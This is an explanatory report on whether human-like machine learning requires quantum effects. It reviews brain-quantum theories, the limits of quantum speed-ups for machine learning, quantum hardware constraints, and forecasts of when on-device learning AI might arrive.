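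Hagan, Hameroff and Tuszyński, in *Quantum Computation in Brain Microtubules?*, agreed that a neuron is unlikely to be both firing and not firing, but said their theory, Orch OR, never required it. They objected that Tegmark had analysed the wrong superposition in microtubules, one whose two positions were at least 24 nanometres apart. In Orch OR, the atoms move by only about the width of an atomic nucleus, roughly ten million times less, so the two states differ much less in their effect on the surroundings. With this and other corrections, they calculated that the superposition would last 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ seconds. They reached 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ seconds by assuming that energy from the cell keeps the nearby water ordered, helped by a surrounding gel of another protein.

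They also objected that Tegmark's formula makes superpositions last longer at higher temperatures, the opposite of what physicists observe. *Quantum Models of Mind* replies that the criticism is itself mistaken about temperature. No measurement has settled the dispute. In *Dimensional convergence at the nanoscale*, Echternach (2026) considers quantum states in microtubules plausible but says researchers still need to measure decoherence times there directly. He calls the link to consciousness unproven.

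### Light, anaesthetics and brain scans

Some experiments have tested how microtubules respond to light. Their protein, tubulin, contains tryptophan, which absorbs ultraviolet light and glows. In 2024 Babcock and colleagues found that it glows more efficiently in assembled microtubules than in separate tubulins, possibly because many molecules emit light together. *Self-referential processing as the biological switch between classical and quantum functioning* describes another experiment, in which energy from absorbed light travelled about 6.6 nanometres along a microtubule, and two anaesthetics reduced this to 5.6 and 5.8 nanometres. Ma and Wang report that the energy persisted for about 10⁻⁸ seconds and that its movement is hard to explain without quantum effects. That duration is 100,000 times Tegmark's figure for microtubules, but still only a hundred-thousandth of a millisecond. The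 experiment also measured energy from absorbed light, whereas Orch OR needs a superposition of the protein itself.

Two papers from 2026 give reasons for caution. *Quantum Information Flow in Microtubule Tryptophan Networks* calculated that a quantum state could spread across an entire microtubule if it were perfectly regular, but that irregularities like those in real microtubules would break the state into patches. *Engineering quantum optical responses of microtubules through tryptophan-network simulations and ultraviolet spectroscopy* found that adding more tryptophan dimmed the glow. The researchers say they would need to time how the light fades to find out whether molecules emitting together are involved.

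Supporters also cite evidence from anaesthesia. In *Microtubule-Stabilizer Epothilone B Delays Anesthetic-Induced Unconsciousness in Rats* (2024), Khan, Huang and colleagues gave eight rats a drug that stabilises microtubules. The rats then took an average of 69 seconds longer to lose consciousness under an anaesthetic gas. The people timing the rats didn't know which injections contained the drug.

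But every session with the drug came after the sessions without it, and rats can build up a tolerance to the gas. The team estimated that tolerance could account for at most 40 of the 69 seconds. Yet four other rats that never received the drug also took 69 seconds longer by the end of a longer series of sessions. Leaving out eight outliers reduced the drug's apparent effect to between 13 and 43 seconds. Another group has found broadly similar effects in mice, according to Ma and Wang. Even if the effect is real, it doesn't have to involve quantum states, because microtubules also carry materials around the cell and help neurons change their connections.

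Kerskens and colleagues used a brain scanner to detect a signal that rose and fell with the heartbeat, which they attributed to entanglement. The signal weakened when people lost consciousness, and some measures of it were related to short-term memory. Wiest (2025), in *A quantum microtubule substrate of consciousness is experimentally supported*, calls this direct physical evidence of an entangled state in the living brain. A critic replied that blood flow and the pulsing of the brain could produce the same signal. As of April 2026, Ma and Wang knew of no independent replication in a peer-reviewed journal.

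### Fisher's proposal about nuclear spins

The physicist Matthew Fisher took the opposite approach and asked what in the brain could protect a quantum state for long enough. In *Quantum Cognition* (2015), he chose the nucleus of phosphorus, which behaves like a tiny magnet whose direction, or spin, can serve as a qubit. Phosphorus nuclei respond only to magnetic fields, while many other kinds are also disturbed by electric fields. Among the common elements in the body, only hydrogen shares this advantage. Adams and Petruccione point out in *Spin quantum computing, spin quantum cognition* (2025) that engineers had already considered phosphorus nuclei set in silicon for quantum computers. Nobody has yet made that design practical.

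Fisher's proposal depends on a long chain of events. An enzyme splits a molecule containing two phosphates and leaves their phosphorus spins entangled. The phosphates combine with calcium to form clusters called Posner molecules, each with six phosphorus nuclei, and neurons absorb the clusters. Whether two clusters can bind inside a neuron depends on their spins. If they bind, they soon break up and release calcium, which makes the neuron more likely to pass on a signal. Clusters in a second neuron may be entangled with those in the first, which would link the two neurons' activity.

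Nearby water would disturb the spins about 1,000 times a second, but a Posner molecule tumbles about 10¹¹ times a second, so the disturbances mostly cancel out. Fisher estimated the survival time from these two rates:

survival time ≈ tumbling rate ÷ (disturbance rate)² = 10¹¹ ÷ (10³)² = 10⁵ seconds, or about a day

Later calculations suggest that the clusters are less symmetrical than Fisher assumed and that entanglement would last less than a second. Ma and Wang report that calcium-43, whose nuclei have spin and should disturb the phosphorus, had the same effect in anaesthetised mice as calcium-40, whose nuclei have no spin. Different forms of lithium and xenon have produced different effects in animals, but there are other explanations, and nobody has observed entangled spins in a Posner molecule.

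The table compares the estimates with the thousandth to a tenth of a second that events in the brain take.

| Quantum state | How long it lasts | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron both firing and not firing | 10⁻²⁰ to 10⁻¹⁹ seconds | Calculation by Tegmark |
| Electrical disturbance in two places on a microtubule | 10⁻¹³ seconds | Calculation by Tegmark |
| Energy from ultraviolet light in a microtubule | About 10⁻⁸ seconds | Experiments reviewed by Ma and Wang |
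| Tubulin in two states | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ seconds | Calculation by Hagan and colleagues |
| The same, with ordered water and a protein gel | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ seconds | Calculation by Hagan and colleagues |
| Phosphorus spins in a Posner molecule | About a day; under a second in a later calculation | Fisher; review by Ma and Wang |

Fisher's spins are the only candidate with a calculated survival time longer than a second. He describes how they could influence neurons, but not what problem this would help the brain solve.

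### What it would take to simulate a quantum brain

Even if the brain uses quantum states, an ordinary computer can calculate what a quantum computer would do. To do this, the ordinary computer stores one number for every possible combination of 0s and 1s in the qubits, and updates the whole list at each step. *n* qubits have 2ⁿ combinations. At 8 bytes per number, 30 qubits take up 8.6 GB, which fits on an RTX 5090, but 50 qubits take up 9 million GB. For 300 qubits, the list would have more entries than there are atoms in the visible universe. A program can save memory by recalculating the numbers when it needs them, but then the time grows exponentially instead. Nobody has found a general way to avoid this exponential growth, or proved that none exists.

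A quantum brain could therefore still be simulated in principle, but more slowly, perhaps too slowly to be useful. The difficulty depends on how many parts are entangled at once. The six spins in one Posner molecule have only 64 combinations. Fisher's simplest example has four molecules with 24 spins in total, and storing their 17 million combinations would take about 130 megabytes, which fits easily on a phone. Ten fully entangled molecules would need 9 billion gigabytes. A quantum computer would therefore be needed only if the brain relied on large entangled groups, which are usually the hardest to protect from decoherence.

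The computing power needed for simulation also matters only if a machine has to copy the brain's method. An ordinary program might learn equally well in some other way.

Penrose makes a different claim, that human understanding is uncomputable. An ordinary computer can simulate a standard quantum computer, given enough time, so a quantum computer can't do anything uncomputable either. If Penrose is right, quantum computers can't have human understanding, so his claim is not a reason to build AI on them. *Neuronal Microtubules and Radiofrequency Waves* explains that he imagined something like quantum computing in the brain, but ending in a kind of collapse that no computer could reproduce. This would require new physics, for which there is no confirmed evidence.

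In *The importance of quantum decoherence in brain processes* (2000), which shares its title with Tegmark's paper, the physicist Henry Stapp argues that thoughts influence the brain through quantum effects that survive decoherence. He says these are not the effects that quantum computers use, so his theory doesn't support the idea that human-like intelligence needs a quantum computer either.

### Being conscious and being able to learn

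Most of these theories are attempts to explain consciousness, but a machine might learn without being conscious. An assistant that felt nothing could still remember a correction and apply it a month later.

The brain processes the colour, shape and movement of a ball in different places, yet a person sees a single ball. Explaining how this happens is called the binding problem. The philosopher David Pearce thinks that quantum effects produce this unity. He predicts that digital computers will never be conscious in any interesting way or efficiently perform complex real-world tasks that require binding.

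A machine's performance is weak evidence of whether it is conscious, but it can test the prediction about tasks. Existing models can identify which of two people in a photo is holding the red cup, so they can connect colours, objects and positions without quantum hardware. Pearce could reply that they will fail at harder tasks, or that they use too much computing to count as efficient. He would then need to specify which tasks, or how much computing is too much.

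### What ordinary chips had done by late 2026

Chapman said artificial neural networks had had "very limited success" when he explained why he thought strong AI needed quantum computers. Neural networks have since become much more capable without simulating the chemistry of a neuron. In July 2025, systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal. By late 2026, neural networks on ordinary chips could hold conversations in more than a hundred languages, and even those on a gaming card did well on graduate-level science questions. An open-weight model had also written the working attacks on Firefox that Epoch AI reported.

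These results refute the claim that advanced language, mathematics or programming needs a quantum computer. They also undermine Welsh's argument about searching a huge store of knowledge. He said AI relies on shortcuts because ordinary computers can't do the full calculation, but the shortcuts turned out to be good enough for a great many questions.

Penrose's argument implies that every program misses some mathematical truth, but not that programs will fail any particular exam. No list of solved problems could therefore disprove it. For the same reason, the argument gives no grounds to expect that a phone will fail to learn how its owner files expenses.

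The claim that human-like learning needs quantum effects also has not been ruled out, because no machine yet learns as well as a person. But there is little evidence for it. Apart from the disputed brain scans, the experiments concern light, anaesthesia and chemistry, and none has shown that a quantum state helps an animal learn. Some of the gap between people and machines can also be explained without quantum effects, by catastrophic forgetting, which Google's Hope design reduced on ordinary chips.

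An experiment like the one with calcium could provide stronger evidence. If two forms of an element were nearly identical except for their nuclear spin, and only one impaired an animal's learning, researchers would have reason to think that nuclear spins matter to learning. They would still have to rule out ordinary chemical differences and then show that no program on an ordinary chip could learn as well by other means.

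## What quantum computers could do for machine learning, and where they could run

Human-like learning probably doesn't require a quantum computer, but one might make learning faster or cheaper. Any benefit to someone with a phone or gaming PC would depend on how many steps the quantum computer saves, how long each of its steps takes, and where it has to be located.

### Fewer steps, but slower ones

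According to *Roadblocks and Opportunities in Quantum Algorithms* (2025), a report on a US government workshop, current quantum technology is unlikely to overtake ordinary chips in operations per second. Any advantage from a quantum computer has to come from solving a problem in fewer operations.

Each combination of 0s and 1s in a set of qubits has a number called an amplitude, which can be positive or negative. Reading the qubits gives one combination at random, and the probability of each is the square of its amplitude. Before reading the qubits, a program has to change the amplitudes so that those of wrong answers cancel out and those of right answers add up, which physicists call interference. If it only put every possible answer into superposition and then read the qubits, it would do no better than guessing.

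Grover's algorithm, a search method, shows how this works. Suppose one of four boxes contains a prize. Two qubits have four combinations, one for each box. Each combination starts with an amplitude of ½, so reading the qubits would give the right box 25% of the time. The program checks all four boxes in superposition and flips the sign of the right box's amplitude, so the amplitudes become ½, ½, ½ and −½. It then replaces each amplitude with twice their average, which is ¼, minus its old value. The wrong boxes go to ½ − ½ = 0 and the right one to ½ + ½ = 1, so reading the qubits always gives the right box. This takes one check, while someone opening boxes one at a time would need 2.25 on average to work out where the prize is.

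Grover's algorithm takes about 0.8 × √*N* checks to search *N* boxes. For a million boxes, that is about 785 checks, compared with an average of 500,000 for an ordinary search. This is called a quadratic speed-up because the number of checks in an ordinary search grows as the square of the number Grover's algorithm needs.

Interference works only if the amplitudes stay accurate, and real qubits make errors. In *Focus beyond quadratic speedups for error-corrected quantum advantage*, Babbush, McClean and colleagues (2020) assume about one error per thousand operations, but useful programs need billions of operations. Engineers therefore spread the information in one reliable "logical" qubit over many physical ones. They repeatedly compare neighbouring qubits, which reveals errors without revealing the stored information. By a common estimate, each logical qubit in a program that long would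 need nearly 2,000 physical qubits.

Error correction also takes time. The Google team estimates that each round of comparisons takes a microsecond and one basic logic operation takes about 170 microseconds. An ordinary chip does the same operation in less than a nanosecond with a few transistors.

Experiments are still tiny. *Demonstration of measurement-free universal fault-tolerant quantum computation* (2025) describes a Grover search on three logical qubits for either of two right answers among eight items. Without errors, one round would always find a right answer. The researchers calculated that with longer-lasting qubits their search would succeed about 67% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

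### Why a quadratic speed-up isn't enough

Suppose a quantum computer takes 10 microseconds per step. Hoefler, Häner and Troyer (2023), in *Disentangling Hype from Practicality*, assume this speed for a machine that might exist in the coming decades. An ordinary chip takes 1 nanosecond per step and does 10,000 steps at a time. If each trial in a search takes one step, *N* trials take:

quantum time = √*N* × 10⁻⁵ seconds

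ordinary time = *N* × 10⁻⁹ ÷ 10⁴ = *N* × 10⁻¹³ seconds

The two computers take the same time when √*N* is 10⁸, so the quantum computer is faster only in searches of more than 10¹⁶ trials. An RTX 5090 does about ten times as many operations a second as the ordinary chip assumed here, which raises the break-even point to 10¹⁸ trials.

If each trial took one step, both machines would take 1,000 seconds, or about 17 minutes, to reach the break-even point of 10¹⁶ trials. But useful trials take more than one step. If each trial meant running a phone-sized model with 3 billion weights on a single token, it would take about 6 billion steps, and both machines would need 190,000 years to break even.

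Babbush and colleagues give a general formula:

break-even time = *q* × (*q* × *S* ÷ *c*)^(1 ÷ (*d* − 1))

Here *q* is the time for one quantum trial, *c* is the time for one ordinary trial, and *S* is how many times faster the ordinary search runs when it uses many processors. The power *d* is 2 for a quadratic speed-up, 3 for a cubic one and so on. The table applies the formula to quadratic speed-ups.

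| Case | Ordinary competitor | Trials needed to break even | Time to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| The example above, one step per trial | 10,000 steps at a time | 10¹⁶ | 17 minutes |
| Babbush and colleagues, simplest plausible trial | One processor core | 3 × 10¹¹ | 2.4 hours |
| The same trial | 3,000 cores | 2 × 10¹⁸ | About a year |
| Babbush and colleagues, an optimisation problem with 512 variables | One core | 4 × 10¹⁵ | 320 days |

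Comparing the quantum computer with 3,000 cores is fair, because it would probably need thousands of ordinary cores just to work out which errors to correct.

Hoefler and colleagues calculated how complicated each trial could be if a quantum computer had to beat one ordinary chip within two weeks. A quadratic speed-up doesn't leave time for even one 16-bit multiplication per trial, but a cubic one leaves time for 45,800, and a quartic one for 2.8 million. Mathematicians have proved that Grover's algorithm, which gives a quadratic speed-up, is essentially the best possible for a search with no other information to go on, as the textbook *Understanding Quantum Information and Computation* (2025) explains. A larger speed-up therefore has to exploit some structure in the problem.

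*Kardashev scale Quantum Computing for Bitcoin Mining* (2026) found that ordinary machines still beat quantum computers on speed and cost, even though mining should suit Grover's algorithm because it consists of trying huge numbers of inputs until one works. *Quantum-Accelerated Self-Consistent Field* (2026) repeats the warning about error correction, but treats a quadratic speed-up as a useful minimum for judging more ambitious methods.

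Few searches in machine learning are large enough to make a quantum computer worthwhile. *Quantum Deep Learning Still Needs a Quantum Leap* (Gundlach, Kukina and colleagues, 2025) surveys quantum methods for training and running neural networks. One use would be searching for the best settings for a training run, such as the number of layers in the network. They estimate that such a search would need 10²⁴ candidates for a quantum computer to be worthwhile. The largest one they knew of had tried several hundred.

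The arithmetic inside a language model doesn't benefit from quantum computing either. Multiplying two *N* × *N* grids of numbers takes about *N*³ operations by the simplest ordinary method and about *N*² by a quantum one, which is *N* times fewer. But Gundlach and colleagues estimate that a quantum computer performs operations 10¹³ times more slowly than the graphics cards the same money would buy. It would break even only if the grids had about 10¹³ rows, and those in Llama 3 405B, a large open-weight model, have about 16,000.

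### Exponential speed-ups and their conditions

An exponential speed-up could easily make up for slow operations. The main hope for one in machine learning is the HHL algorithm, which Aram Harrow, Avinatan Hassidim and Seth Lloyd invented in 2008. It solves linear equations, such as *x* + *y* = 5 and *x* − *y* = 1, and fitting a model to data often requires solving many of them at once. With a million unknowns, an ordinary computer needs a million steps just to write down the answer. HHL stores the answer in the amplitudes of 20 qubits, which have just over a million combinations. Its number of steps grows only with the logarithm of the number of unknowns.

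The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in *Quantum Machine Learning Algorithms*, set out the conditions this depends on. The essay appeared in Nature Physics as *Read the fine print* (2015). He gives the time roughly as:

time ≈ log *n* × *κ* × *s* ÷ *ε*

Here *n* is the number of unknowns, *s* is how many of them appear in each equation, and *ε* is the acceptable error. The remaining term, *κ*, is large when a small change in the data can completely change the answer. For example, *x* + *y* = 2 and *x* + 1.001*y* = 2.001 have the solution *x* = 1, *y* = 1. Changing 2.001 to 2.002 gives *x* = 0, *y* = 2. For these equations *κ* is about 4,000, so HHL would take thousands of times longer than for equations with a small *κ*. If *κ* or *s* grows in proportion to *n*, the exponential speed-up disappears. Nearly all of a standard language model's weights are non-zero, so equations that used them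 directly would have a very large *s*.

The quantum computer also has to load the data. Hoefler and colleagues estimate that even their future machine, with 10,000 logical qubits, would read only 1 gigabit a second, a ten-thousandth of what an ordinary AI chip can read. At that rate, reading a model with 3 billion 4-bit weights would take 12 seconds, while a phone can read the same weights more than 30 times a second. Hoefler and colleagues conclude that quantum computers suit problems that need a lot of computing on very little data.

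Many proposals avoid this limit by assuming a quantum memory, called QRAM, that can look up all its contents in superposition. Gundlach and colleagues say building one that corrects its own errors may be as hard as building the quantum computer itself, or impossible. Aaronson says the memory would also have to work without a separate processor for each stored number, because that many ordinary processors could solve the equations almost as quickly by themselves.

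Finally, reading the answer from the 20 qubits gives just one of the million positions, usually one where the solution is large. Finding the value of a particular unknown generally takes about a million repetitions, which also removes the speed-up. HHL is useful when somebody needs only a summary of the solution, such as whether it resembles a known pattern.

Some machine-learning tasks might meet these conditions. Developers of language models group similar documents to find duplicates and choose what to train on. A quantum method could in theory do this exponentially faster, given QRAM and data that form clear groups. Another quantum method imitates the training of very wide neural networks, and its inventors checked that a standard collection of handwritten digits meets HHL's conditions. But as far as Gundlach and colleagues know, this method produces a trained network's answers without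 producing its weights, so a phone would have no trained network to download.

### Ordinary algorithms that caught up

Even a quantum algorithm that meets all these conditions may lose its advantage when somebody finds a better ordinary algorithm. This happened to the product recommendation algorithm in *Quantum Recommendation Systems* (Kerenidis and Prakash, 2016), which covers every step from loading the data to giving the recommendation. It works on a table of customers and products. If customers' tastes fall into a few groups, it can pick out a product that a customer will probably like without filling in the rest of the table. It was exponentially faster than any ordinary method known at the time.

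*A quantum-inspired classical algorithm for recommendation systems* (Tang, 2018) describes an ordinary algorithm that nearly matches the quantum one. Tang found it while trying to prove that no ordinary algorithm could match the quantum one. The quantum algorithm stores its data so that the right amplitudes are easy to prepare. Tang noticed that the same arrangement lets an ordinary computer choose entries at random, with probabilities proportional to the squares of their values. If a customer's ratings are 3 and 4, the squares are 9 and 16, so the computer chooses the first 36% of the time and the second 64%. Reading qubits would give the same odds. A small sample chosen this way is enough to work out the main patterns in the table of ratings.

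Tang's algorithm removed the exponential advantage but was still slower than the quantum one. Its running time grows with roughly the twelfth power of the number of taste groups, so ten groups alone contribute a factor of 10¹². Tang said it wasn't practical as it stood, though the actual running time was probably lower. *Quantum-inspired algorithms in practice* (Arrazola, Delgado and colleagues, 2019) found that such algorithms ran faster than the theory suggested. The algorithms worked well only on enormous tables with very few underlying patterns and a small *κ*, conditions that real data often don't meet.

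The idea spread to other problems. *Quantum-Inspired Classical Algorithms for Singular Value Transformation* (2019) describes how Tang later matched a quantum algorithm for principal component analysis, which finds the main directions in which data vary. Tang suggested that if a future quantum algorithm assumes its data are easy to load as amplitudes, it should be compared with an ordinary algorithm that can sample the same data.

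### Training signals that vanish

Researchers have also built quantum versions of neural networks, which are sequences of quantum operations with adjustable settings that serve as weights. A quantum computer runs the sequence, and an ordinary computer uses the results to adjust the settings to reduce the error, much as in conventional training.

In many designs, the training signal vanishes as the number of qubits grows, a problem researchers call a barren plateau. Almost every choice of settings gives nearly the same error, so the ordinary computer can't determine which way to adjust them. If the typical difference between settings halves with every two extra qubits, it is about a billionth at 60 qubits. Each run of the quantum computer gives a partly random result, so measuring such a small difference would take around 10¹⁸ runs, or more than 300,000 years at 10 microseconds per run.

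Some designs avoid barren plateaus, but perhaps only by becoming simple enough for an ordinary computer to simulate. Cerezo, Larocca and colleagues (2023), in *Does provable absence of barren plateaus imply classical simulability?*, point out that the training signal vanishes because it is spread over exponentially many possibilities. Common ways of preventing this restrict the calculation to a much smaller set, which an ordinary computer can track. In every standard design they examined, an ordinary computer could calculate the error during training, though it sometimes needed measurements from a quantum device first.

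They don't claim to have proved this for all designs. Well-chosen initial settings might lead training to a useful region of an otherwise flat landscape. Simulation on an ordinary computer might be possible but slow enough that a quantum computer would still save time. They also constructed an exception, which they call highly contrived.

The tests available in 2024 gave no reason to prefer quantum models. *Better than classical?*, by Joseph Bowles, Shahnawaz Ahmed and Maria Schuld, compared 12 popular quantum models with ordinary ones on 160 small datasets. The ordinary models did better overall, even without special tuning. Removing entanglement from a quantum model often left it as accurate or made it more accurate, so the models' performance didn't seem to depend on being quantum. The study had to use problems small enough to simulate on an ordinary computer, so it can't show how larger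 quantum models would perform.

### The strongest results of 2025 and 2026

Supporters say the sceptics have ruled out too much. In *The Unexaggerated Magic of Quantum*, a guest post for The Quantum Insider, Shai Phillips notes that Hoefler and colleagues' objection to quadratic speed-ups doesn't apply to exponential ones. He cites a 2020 proof of an exponential speed-up in sorting ordinary data into categories, and a study that found ways to load some images and financial data quickly. He also lists projects that companies have announced, including one by IonQ and Hyundai to improve the "brain" of Boston Dynamics' robots, but none of these is a measured speed-up.

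Huang, Broughton and colleagues (2025) write in *Generative quantum advantage for classical and quantum problems* that proofs like the one from 2020 often rely on somewhat artificial problems, such as a calculation from cryptography presented as a learning task. Their own study, from Google, examined generation, in which a model learns from examples and then produces new ones, as a language model does with text. Under standard assumptions about which problems are hard, they proved that some patterns of 0s and 1s are easy for a quantum computer to learn from examples and reproduce but hard for any ordinary computer to reproduce.

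An ordinary computer can train these models efficiently, which fits Cerezo and colleagues' argument. Only generating output from them needs a quantum computer. Google did this on a superconducting chip with 68 qubits and scored how closely the output matched the intended pattern. Google also used data from an earlier 67-qubit experiment to estimate performance on patterns too complex for an ordinary computer to simulate. Despite hardware errors, the quantum models scored well above current ordinary ones.

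But the patterns came from quantum circuits, so a quantum computer should do well on this task. The experiment doesn't show that a quantum model would write better sentences or recognise more photos. Google's other experiment used up to 40 qubits to learn shorter versions of quantum programs that simulate physics. This could make quantum computers more useful, but it has no direct use in a personal assistant.

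*Exponential quantum advantage in processing massive classical data* (Zhao, Zlokapa and colleagues, April 2026) covers tasks closer to everyday machine learning, such as deciding whether a film review is positive. It proves that a quantum computer can do them with exponentially less memory than an ordinary computer that sees the same number of examples. The proof doesn't depend on unproven assumptions about which problems are hard, and the quantum computer needs no QRAM.

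Their method uses each example once and then discards it, so the quantum computer takes in the data without storing them. Amplitudes can point in directions between positive and negative, and each example turns one of them slightly. If a million examples are drawn at random from 1,000 possible inputs, each input appears about 1,000 times. Turning its amplitude by 0.18 degrees each time adds up to about 180 degrees, which flips the sign just as the check in Grover's algorithm does. A program that needs this operation ten times requires about 100 times as many examples as one that needs it once.

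No quantum computer has run this method on these tasks. The team used ordinary computers to estimate how it would perform on film reviews and on measurements of gene activity in blood cells. It would need fewer than 60 logical qubits, while the general-purpose classical methods they compared it with had to store ten thousand to a million times as many numbers. The team left comparisons with methods tailored to each dataset for later. The proof that the problem is hard for ordinary computers relies on specially constructed data, so real data may be easier.

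A personal device wouldn't gain much from this saving. Even a million times 60 is only 60 million numbers, or about 240 megabytes at four bytes each, which fits on a phone. Zhao and colleagues say an ordinary computer with enough memory would take a comparable number of steps and might finish sooner, because its operations are faster. The advantage would matter for data too big for any ordinary memory, such as the output of large scientific instruments. It applies to simple methods of classifying and summarising data, but nobody has extended it to training a language model.

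The quantum computer produces a small ordinary model that can classify new examples without quantum hardware. If the method works at scale, a data centre could use a quantum computer to condense an enormous dataset and send the resulting model to a phone.

### Physics, chemistry and better chips

Quantum computers have a clearer advantage when the data are already quantum. An ordinary instrument has to measure each particle straight away, which destroys its superposition. A quantum computer could store the states of several particles and measure them together, which can reveal patterns that would take exponentially longer to find with separate measurements. Huang and another team proved this in 2022 and demonstrated it on Google hardware. Gundlach and colleagues doubt that the advantage carries over to language or images, so it may be useful mainly in physics and chemistry research.

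Chemistry also avoids most of the problems that make HHL difficult to use. The input is a short list of a molecule's atoms and their positions, and the answer can be a single number, such as the energy of a reaction. To calculate that answer, an ordinary computer may have to track exponentially many combinations. Hoefler and colleagues consider chemistry and materials science the most promising uses of quantum computers.

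These calculations need much larger machines than exist now. *Strategic Plan for Neutral Atom Quantum Computation* (2026) says that recent experiments reported to outperform ordinary computers on artificial tasks used a few thousand quantum operations. It estimates that chemistry and materials calculations will need between a billion and a trillion. If each operation took 10 microseconds and they ran one after another, a billion would take about three hours and a trillion almost four months.

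A quantum computer might eventually help chemists find a material that lets memory chips use less energy. Memory uses much of the energy when a phone runs a language model, so such a material would allow a larger model or a longer conversation. Chemists would still have to make the material, and manufacturers would have to build factories that could use it.

### Why the quantum computer would stay in a data centre

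Most of the hardware in a quantum computer exists to protect the qubits. Superconducting chips like Google's work at about a hundredth of a degree above absolute zero, inside a refrigerator that can be taller than a person. Its compressor and pumps typically draw 10 kilowatts or more, several times what an American wall socket supplies. Machines that use ions (charged atoms) need a vacuum chamber and precisely controlled lasers. Babbush and colleagues estimate that an error-corrected ion machine would take about 17 milliseconds per logic operation, 100 times as long as a superconducting machine.

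The table shows some existing machines and IBM's plans as the company described them in 2025.

| Machine | Qubits | Errors or planned operations | Setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Willow, December 2024 | 105 physical | About 3 errors per 1,000 two-qubit operations | Refrigerator near absolute zero |
| Quantinuum Helios, November 2025 | 98 physical | About 0.8 errors per 1,000 two-qubit operations | Vacuum chamber with lasers |
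| IBM Starling, planned for 2029 | 200 logical | 100 million operations | Data centre |
| IBM Blue Jay, planned for 2033 | 2,000 logical | 1 billion operations | Data centre |
| SpinQ's desktop machines | 2 or 3 physical | For teaching | Room temperature |

If each logical qubit takes nearly 2,000 physical qubits, Zhao and colleagues' 60 logical qubits would need about 115,000 physical qubits, and Hoefler and colleagues' 10,000 would need about 19 million. IBM plans to use a form of error correction that needs far fewer physical qubits. Even so, its Blue Jay machine would only just reach the lower end of the range that *Strategic Plan for Neutral Atom Quantum Computation* gives for chemistry. IonQ has set a more ambitious target of 2 million physical qubits by 2030. These are company plans, and none involves a machine for the home.

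The Chinese company SpinQ sells quantum computers that fit on a desk. They use the spins of atomic nuclei in a magnetic field and work at room temperature. But a phone has enough memory to simulate more than 20 qubits, so it can do everything these machines do.

Besides qubits that work at room temperature, a useful quantum computer in a laptop would need lasers or other equipment to control thousands or millions of them, and ordinary processors to correct their errors. Gundlach and colleagues say quantum computers that compute with light might run faster than superconducting ones, though the light-based machines also have drawbacks.

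People can already use quantum computers over the internet. IBM put a five-qubit machine online in 2016, and several companies now rent out larger ones. An assistant on a phone could use one too, for example by sending a description of a molecule and receiving the molecule's energy. Both messages would be short, so the connection would add little delay. The phone would still run its own language model on an ordinary chip, because a quantum computer that took 12 seconds just to read the weights would be too slow for conversation.

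## Forecasts of when such systems will exist and reach personal devices

Predicting when human-like learning will run on personal devices requires estimating when it will first exist anywhere and how long it will then take to reach consumer devices. Forecasters have published plenty of dates for the first part, though many are for other kinds of advanced AI. The closest questions, from the Forecasting Research Institute and Metaculus, are about when general AI will exist, not what hardware it will run on. The older Metaculus question about hardware comes closer to combining the two parts, and its median answer implied that five years wouldn't be long enough to fit a human-level AI on a gaming PC.

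### What became of the forecasts for the 2020s

In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), Hans Moravec predicted when cheap computers would match the brain, which he estimated from the retina to perform 10¹⁴ calculations a second. He argued that nobody would use a $20 million supercomputer to do what any person can do, so human-like machines would make economic sense only when the computer needed to run one cost about $1,000. Computer performance was then doubling every year, and he expected home computers to reach the brain's speed before 2030 and computers suitable for human-like robots to appear in the 2020s. He thought this would happen without quantum computers.

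Consumer graphics cards reached the forecast speed on time. The RTX 4090 came close by January 2023, and the RTX 5090 slightly exceeds it. Whether they also met the price target depends on how Moravec's unit, general-purpose computer instructions, converts to FLOP. Grace (2015), writing for the research group AI Impacts, converted his estimate to about 30 trillion FLOP/s. At the RTX 5090's list price of $1,999, $1,000 buys about 53 trillion FLOP/s, which is above that estimate. At the $6,599 that shops were charging in late 2026, it buys about 16 trillion, which is below it.

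Moravec had lost some confidence by 2009, when he said closing the gap would take another 20 or 30 years, apparently because he thought prices had stopped falling so quickly. Grace found that prices in 2015 still fitted his original curve, and his original forecast turned out better than his 2009 revision.

Memory has not kept up with processing speed. Computers had usually come with about one megabyte of memory for every million instructions per second, and Moravec thought the brain had a similar ratio, with 100 terabytes stored in its synapses. The RTX 5090 has the speed he wanted but only 32 GB of memory, about 1/3,000 of what he expected at that speed.

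Inventor and author Ray Kurzweil set a higher target, telling Forbes in *Long Live AI* (2005) that matching the brain would take 10¹⁶ calculations a second, which $1,000 would buy by around 2020. Reaching that speed in ordinary arithmetic would take 95 RTX 5090s, or about $190,000 at list price. Three cards could reach it using their AI circuits, but only at NVIDIA's best-case speed for 4-bit numbers.

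Kurzweil called hardware "necessary but not sufficient", as quoted in AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*. He expected the software to come from studying the brain, because scanners were improving exponentially. He also expected computers to pass the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a computer from a person by talking to both, by the end of the 2020s. AI Impacts objects that he never worked out how many years the software would take.

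Brain research hasn't delivered what Kurzweil hoped for. Byrnes wrote in 2025 that nobody yet knew how the cortex works. Developers instead achieved fluent conversation by training networks on huge amounts of text, so Kurzweil could be right about the Turing test for the wrong reason. Passing the test also wouldn't show human-like learning, because an hour's conversation fits in a model's input and the judge doesn't come back a month later to test what it remembers.

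Grace calculated in 2015 that renting enough computing to match Moravec's estimate for the brain cost about $3 an hour. If his estimate was right and hardware mattered much more than software, she wrote, "we would already be in the robot revolution". Gaming PCs now have that much computing, but none can learn a job from its owner, so the date when hardware becomes cheap enough is a poor guide to when human-like learning will arrive. The brain may do more computing than Moravec thought, or the missing pieces may be memory and a learning method.

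Moravec predicted that big computers "at the factory" would do the training and that each robot would receive a copy of the result. Most AI is now trained this way, and language models reach personal devices as copies.

### Dates for AI that learns on the job

In a June 2025 essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast, Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers, gave even odds that by 2032 AI would learn any white-collar job as easily and quickly as a person. His example was an AI video editor that, after six months, understood his preferences and audience as well as a human editor would.

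Patel had spent over 100 hours trying to get language models to do small tasks for his podcast, such as tidying transcripts, and rated their work five out of ten. The models improved when he corrected them, but lost the improvement when the session ended. He compared this to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away after one mistake and giving the next student written notes.

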